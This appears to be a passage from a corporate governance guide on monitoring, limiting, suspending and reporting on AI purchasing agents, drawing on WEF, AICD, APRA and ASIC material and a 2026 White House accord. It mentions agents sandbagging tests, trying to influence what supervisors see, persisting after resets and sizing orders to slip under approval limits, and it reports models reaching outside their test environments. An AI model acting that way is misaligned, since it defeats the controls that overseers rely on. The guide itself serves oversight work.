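Suppose AI agents send a reviewer 100 requests a day, and each needs six minutes of review. In six hours she can review 60, so 40 are left over each day. After a five-day week, the backlog is 200 requests, which would take her more than three days to clear even if the agents sent no new ones. In practice, she will probably speed up. To finish 100 reviews in six hours, she can spend only 3.6 minutes on each, 40% less than it needs. The company's records would then show that a person had reviewed every request, but not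 that she had rushed the reviews.

The manufacturer has several ways to make the numbers work:

| Change | What it would take | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | Two people, with 12 hours between them | Costs more and leaves little cover for absences |
| Review less | Send 3% of actions instead of 5% | Someone must choose which 40 reviews to drop |
| Review faster | Cut each review to 3.6 minutes without losing accuracy | Better displays may increase speed but not accuracy |
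| Slow the agents | Limit them to 1,200 actions a day | Gives up some of the benefit of using agents |

Reviewing fewer cases is often the best choice, provided the company drops the right ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain ones. At the manufacturer, many of the 100 requests might be orders slightly above $2,000 for parts it buys every month. With the risk owner's agreement, the ordering system could approve these if the price is within 5% of the last one and stock records show a need.

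The choice of cases matters much more than the difference between 3% and 5%. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 2,000 daily actions contain a serious error. If the reviewer's 60 cases are a random sample, they will include 0.6 errors a day on average, and if she catches half of those, she will stop about one every three days. If she instead reviews the 60 actions ranked riskiest, and these include 12 of the 20 errors, she will stop six a day at the same catch rate. A random 3% sample is therefore useful for measuring how agents perform, but reviewing it stops very few of their mistakes.

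Irreversible acts should come first. If they made up 0.8% of the manufacturer's actions, as in Anthropic's data, there would be 16 a day:

16 × 6 minutes = 96 minutes

The reviewer could examine all of them and have well over four hours left for decisions about individuals, unusual orders and anything else the rules can't settle. If she spent fifteen minutes on each irreversible act, that would take four hours and leave time for 20 ordinary reviews.

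The six-hour figure also assumes that requests arrive evenly. If 40 arrive at nine o'clock, the last will wait four hours while the agents keep producing more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends setting a maximum number of approvals per hour, and adding reviewers or pausing low-priority agents when demand exceeds it. At six minutes per request, the maximum would be ten an hour. The software should enforce this limit, since a reviewer under pressure is unlikely to report that she is rushing.

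The company would still need to know how many errors she catches. It could slip three known-bad requests into her queue each day and set the ordering system to block any of them she approves. Over 20 working days she would see 60. If she caught 45, her detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The tests would take up 5% of her capacity, so she could handle only 57 real requests a day.

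A reviewer who catches 75% of planted errors may catch fewer of the real ones, which could be harder to spot. The manufacturer might accept that risk for a $3,000 order of bearings it can return. For an action it cannot undo, it could require a second person to decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer, or bar the agent from taking it.

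## Monitoring agents, reporting to the board and withdrawing authority

A buyer who catches 75% of bad orders lets the rest through, and many of an agent's actions never reach a person. A company therefore needs to know what its agents have done and who can stop them, and its directors need an accurate account of both. The World Economic Forum has written in detail about monitoring and stopping agents, while AICD and Australia's regulators say more about what should be reported to the board.

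### The register and the logs

An AI register is the company's list of approved AI systems, with key facts about each. AICD recommends a regular process for updating it. Where AI comes built into ordinary business software, the company can flag it in its wider inventory of digital systems. The World Economic Forum suggests using the ACAPs, the written authorisations, as the basis for a register of agents. The manufacturer's entry for its purchasing agent might look like this:

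| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment owner | Head of purchasing |
| Risk owner | Chief operating officer |
| Spending without approval | $2,000 an order, $10,000 a day |
| Connected systems | Stock records, production forecast, ordering system, email |
| Last authorised | 12 May |
| Next review | 12 November |
| Who can suspend it | Buyer on duty or IT help desk |

A register of approved systems omits any that nobody approved. The manufacturer can look for these by comparing the register with the accounts its IT team has issued. If there are 23 active agent accounts and only 20 entries, three agents are missing from the register. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) found that many of the large financial firms it examined had no technical barrier to unapproved AI tools and relied on telling staff the policy or on finding out afterwards.

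The World Economic Forum wants companies to be able to reconstruct every consequential event: what information and tools the agent used, which checkpoint the action reached, who approved it and what happened next. For an order of 500 bearings, for example, the log should include the forecast the agent read, the order it proposed, the buyer's approval and the supplier's confirmation. If the log contained only "order placed", nobody could tell whether the agent misread the forecast or the forecast was wrong.

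The log entries should come from the company's own systems, because an agent's account of its work can be mistaken. The agent should also have no permission to edit the log.

### Breaches, near-misses and drift

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to place a $3,000 order without approval. If the ordering system refuses, the company has a blocked attempt to investigate. If the order goes through because an engineer raised the limit, the agent has breached its authorisation. The company should count blocked attempts and breaches separately, because a hundred blocked attempts with no breaches is a better result than two breaches, but would look far worse in a combined total.

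The World Economic Forum also wants companies to record near-misses, so they can strengthen a control before a failure repeats. For example, the agent might misread a forecast and try to buy $40,000 of bolts, but the ordering system blocks the purchase. The company loses nothing, but the agent could make the same mistake with washers, which are cheap enough for the order to go through.

An agent can also change its behaviour without crossing any limit. If the average order it places without approval rises from $1,100 in its first month to $1,750 in its sixth, prices may have risen, or the agent may be sizing orders to stay under $2,000. To detect such drift, the company records the agent's version, settings and authority at release and repeats the original tests at intervals. Software can flag the change in order size, but an experienced buyer has to judge whether prices explain it.

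Some signs warrant stopping an agent immediately. The World Economic Forum's examples include collecting unusual data or credentials, trying to influence what supervisors see, persisting after a reset, and deliberately underperforming in tests. An ordinary fault could explain some of these, but the company can investigate after containing the agent.

### Who may stop an agent

The World Economic Forum expects every live agent to have a named operations owner on call, who intervenes when the agent crosses a boundary and coordinates the response. The risk owner, not the board, then decides what authority the agent should have.

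The manufacturer's purchasing agent began placing duplicate orders on a Friday evening, when the head of purchasing was at home. It makes sense to let many people suspend an agent and very few restart it. If a buyer suspends it by mistake, the company loses a few hours of automated ordering, whereas restarting it too early may repeat the original loss.

A company can suspend an agent without much disruption only if people can take over its work. APRA expects credible fallback processes wherever AI supports a critical operation. The manufacturer's buyers would need to know how to place orders by hand and have an up-to-date list of what the agent had already ordered.

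The time that matters runs from the agent's first wrong action, not from the moment somebody reaches for the off switch. Suppose the daily spending cap fails, and the agent repeats a $1,900 order every two minutes. Someone notices after three hours and takes ten minutes to suspend it:

190 minutes ÷ 2 = 95 orders

95 × $1,900 = $180,500

Halving the time it takes to suspend the agent would save less than $5,000. Halving the time it takes to notice would save $85,500.

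APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) summarises nine roundtables the regulators held in June and July with more than 380 organisations. Participants thought boards should ask whether the company had settled its key escalation and shutdown decisions before an incident, and had tested them under pressure. A decision that people would first debate during an incident counts as a priority gap. The roundtables were mainly about cyber attacks, although the regulators also mention unintended actions by increasingly autonomous agents.

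The same question is also useful for a company's own agents. A board that meets every month or two can't suspend an agent at short notice, but it can decide in advance who may do so and how serious an incident must be before someone calls the chair.

### Re-authorisation and retirement

An agent's approval comes with a review date, but some events should bring the review forward. The World Economic Forum's triggers include incidents, drift, and changes in the agent's scope, tools, authority, operating context or risk tier. The people responsible then reassess the agent, record which parts of the ACAP have changed and why, and obtain new approvals where the change requires them. A person must review any update to the agent, so the system can't apply its own improvements automatically.

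The manufacturer may not learn that a trigger has occurred, since a vendor might replace the model behind the purchasing agent overnight. APRA found that contracts with AI suppliers often lagged behind practice, with few specific terms on model updates, incident notification or audit rights. The manufacturer's contract should therefore require notice of model changes, and the manufacturer should repeat its tests on the new version before the agent places more orders.

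Missing a review date also needs to have a consequence. If the agent can carry on as before, busy managers will let the date pass. It is safer for the agent's unsupervised authority to expire on that date, so that the ordering system sends every order to a buyer until the risk owner signs again. The head of purchasing then has a good reason to arrange the review on time.

The risk owner can withdraw some of an agent's authority without switching it off. After two bad orders, for example, she could cut its unsupervised limit from $2,000 to $500 or remove its access to email. She should need much weaker evidence to reduce the agent's authority than to widen it, because a wrongly reduced limit mostly wastes buyers' time.

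The World Economic Forum treats retirement as a controlled change too. For the purchasing agent, it might involve these steps:

- IT staff disable the agent's account and keys, and its connections to the stock, ordering and email systems.
- Engineers remove scheduled jobs and any route by which another agent could call it.
- The head of purchasing gives its open orders and supplier conversations to a named buyer.
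- Someone tries the old login and confirms that it fails.
- The register shows the retirement date, and the company keeps the logs.

APRA found weaknesses in how firms decommissioned AI, and found that they had not yet adapted their identity and access management to non-human users. When an employee resigns, the personnel department tells IT to close her account, but probably nobody tells IT when a team stops using an agent. The problem is worse if five agents share one login, because the company can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the other four.

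### What boards should hear

AICD wants reports to show the board where the company uses AI, how the systems perform and where risks are emerging or growing. The reports should avoid unnecessary technical language and let directors judge whether the company's use of AI still fits its strategy and risk appetite. AICD's red flags include AI risks that nobody reports to the board or escalates in time. This advice covers AI in general, and AICD leaves each board and its management to choose specific measures for agents.

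APRA sent its letter on 30 April 2026, according to a later ASIC media release. The letter draws on a late 2025 review of selected large banks, insurers and trustees of superannuation (retirement savings) funds. APRA found that boards were keen on AI's benefits, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management. It also found too much reliance on vendors' presentations and summaries. At a minimum, APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set direction and challenge executives, and to oversee a strategy supported by monitoring and clear triggers for action when AI does not operate as expected.

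A trigger connects a figure in a report to a decision. The manufacturer's board could resolve, for instance, that an agent loses its power to spend if a drill shows that suspending it takes longer than 15 minutes. The manufacturer would do this voluntarily, since APRA supervises only financial firms. The letter creates no new standard for those firms, but APRA intends to take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against those that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

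ASIC (2026) wrote to financial licensees and market participants on 8 May and asked them to table the letter at their boards. The letter concerns cyber attacks that use powerful AI models, not agents that a company runs itself, but its standard for board reporting can easily be applied to those agents too. ASIC wants boards to receive reports on how well controls work, "not just activity", and to rely on evidence such as test results and audit findings as well as assurances. For example, a report that an ordering system refused all 40 test orders above the limit gives the board evidence about a control, while a report that agents completed 126,000 actions in a quarter only describes activity.

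On 2 June 2026, NACD published a signed article by Magee, a company director and chair of its Nashville chapter. Only members can read most of it. According to the public key points, an AI-generated summary that NACD's editors reviewed, boards should oversee management's audits of agents' transactions.

An audit committee can check with little effort whether management could reconstruct what an agent did. It could pick ten of the purchasing agent's orders from the ledger and give management two days to trace each one back to the forecast, the limit that applied and the person who granted the authority.

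### A quarterly report on one page

The manufacturer's board might receive a page like this. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | When to ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 18 | 23, including 3 found outside the register | The number rises unexpectedly, or any agent is missing from the register |
| Agents without a named owner | 0 | 2 | Any above zero |
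| Attempts that a limit blocked | 40 | 130 | A sharp rise, or a fall to zero |
| Actions that breached a limit | 1 | 2 | Any above zero |
| Near-misses that staff reported | 9 | 3 | A fall while agents do more work |
| Slowest suspension in a drill | 12 minutes | 47 minutes | Longer than the board's 15-minute maximum |
| Agents past their review date | 1 | 4 | Any that can spend money or contact customers |
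| Agents with authority widened | 2 | 6 | Any widening after a breach, or without new evidence |
| Agents with authority cut | 1 | 0 | No cuts despite breaches |
| Retired agents whose login still works | 0 | 1 | Any above zero |
| Running cost | $31,000 | $58,000 | Cost grows faster than the agents' work |

Blocked attempts more than tripled to 130, and the average per agent rose from about 2.2 to 5.7. Management might explain that 95 of them came from one agent that kept trying to order from a supplier whose approval had lapsed. The other 35 would be fewer than last quarter's total. A director could still ask why nobody dealt with the agent after its first ten attempts.

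With five more agents in use, the fall in reported near-misses more likely means that staff have stopped reporting them than that fewer are happening. Staff may have found that a report leads to blame or extra paperwork. A fall in blocked attempts to zero would also be suspicious, since the monitoring might have failed.

The two breaches are more worrying because agents' authority was increased six times and never reduced. Directors should ask whether any agent that breached a limit was also given more authority, and who approved it.

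The report gives the slowest suspension time because an average could obscure it. If eleven drills took four minutes each and the twelfth took 47, the average would be 7.6 minutes, well within the board's maximum, even though the agent that took 47 minutes to suspend might be the one that pays suppliers.

Monitoring an agent's costs can reveal faults as well as budget problems. AICD notes that companies generally pay for AI models by the token, a small unit of text, and that Australian business leaders were publicly complaining about rising costs in June 2026. An agent stuck in a loop keeps using tokens, which adds to the bill even if the agent never places an order.

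Someone other than the agents' owners should compile these figures from the logs, since the owners have an interest in how the figures look. A quarterly page would also be too late to alert the board to a serious failure. The manufacturer could require a call to the chair of its audit and risk committee within 24 hours of any breach that commits more than $50,000, the most its board allows agents to commit in a day without human approval.

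### Outside assurance

AICD says external auditors can independently verify that controls work and bring expertise that a company's staff may lack. A small organisation could buy a narrow test, such as a check on how an internal AI system uses one sensitive dataset. Larger companies may also want an outside expert to advise the board periodically and compare the company with its peers. AICD warns against relying too heavily on outsiders, because companies increasingly need this expertise themselves.

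APRA is more critical of how assurance works in practice. Firms relied on samples and checks at a single point in time, which suit AI models poorly because the models can change and degrade. Few firms monitored continuously for problems such as drift or failed controls. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents.

Sampling is also weak at finding rare events. The manufacturer's agents take 2,000 actions a day, or 126,000 in a quarter of 63 working days. Suppose an auditor examines 200 at random and finds no breaches. By the rule of three, the breach rate is probably below about 1.5%:

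3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

1.5% × 126,000 = 1,890

A sample can therefore contain no breaches even when the agent has committed almost 1,900. Software can compare all 126,000 actions with the fixed limits, so the auditor's time is better spent checking that software, attempting prohibited actions from a test account and timing how long it takes to suspend the agent. Samples remain useful for questions that no rule settles, such as whether the agent chose a sensible supplier. The auditor should not be the firm that installed the agent.

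### Models that left their limits in 2026

Limits on an agent depend on the controls that enforce them, and in 2026 those controls failed at several companies that build the models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

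These incidents give reason to doubt that a test environment is always closed, so the manufacturer's sandbox should hold no live credentials, and staff should monitor an agent there as they would in live use. Because the incidents happened during developers' own testing, they don't show how often an ordinary purchasing agent would exceed its limits.

Suppose the manufacturer tests a new version of its purchasing agent in the sandbox, and the agent keeps trying to order from unapproved suppliers, which its instructions forbid. The ordering system blocks each order, but the chief operating officer would still be right to delay the release until engineers find the cause.

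An executive can cancel a release like this without the board ever hearing about it. The company should record who decided, on what evidence, and when it told the board.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The two-page document bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported. It asks companies that develop the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

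- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

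The board has a much clearer role in the arrangement Infosecurity Magazine describes than in the World Economic Forum's playbook. Executives can't easily keep bad news from the committee, because it hears from the outside auditor as well as from staff. The magazine's account does not mention a power to stop a model, but a committee that must ensure problems are fixed could reasonably claim one.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies might receive clean reports based on quite different tests. The accord also covers only companies that develop advanced models, so a manufacturer that buys an agent from one of them has no duties under it.

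The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged in the accord that its measures might eventually become law. An executive order issued the same day called for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. In the meantime, a company that buys from a signatory could ask who audited the controls on the model behind its agent, what the auditor tested, and whether the board committee has seen the results.
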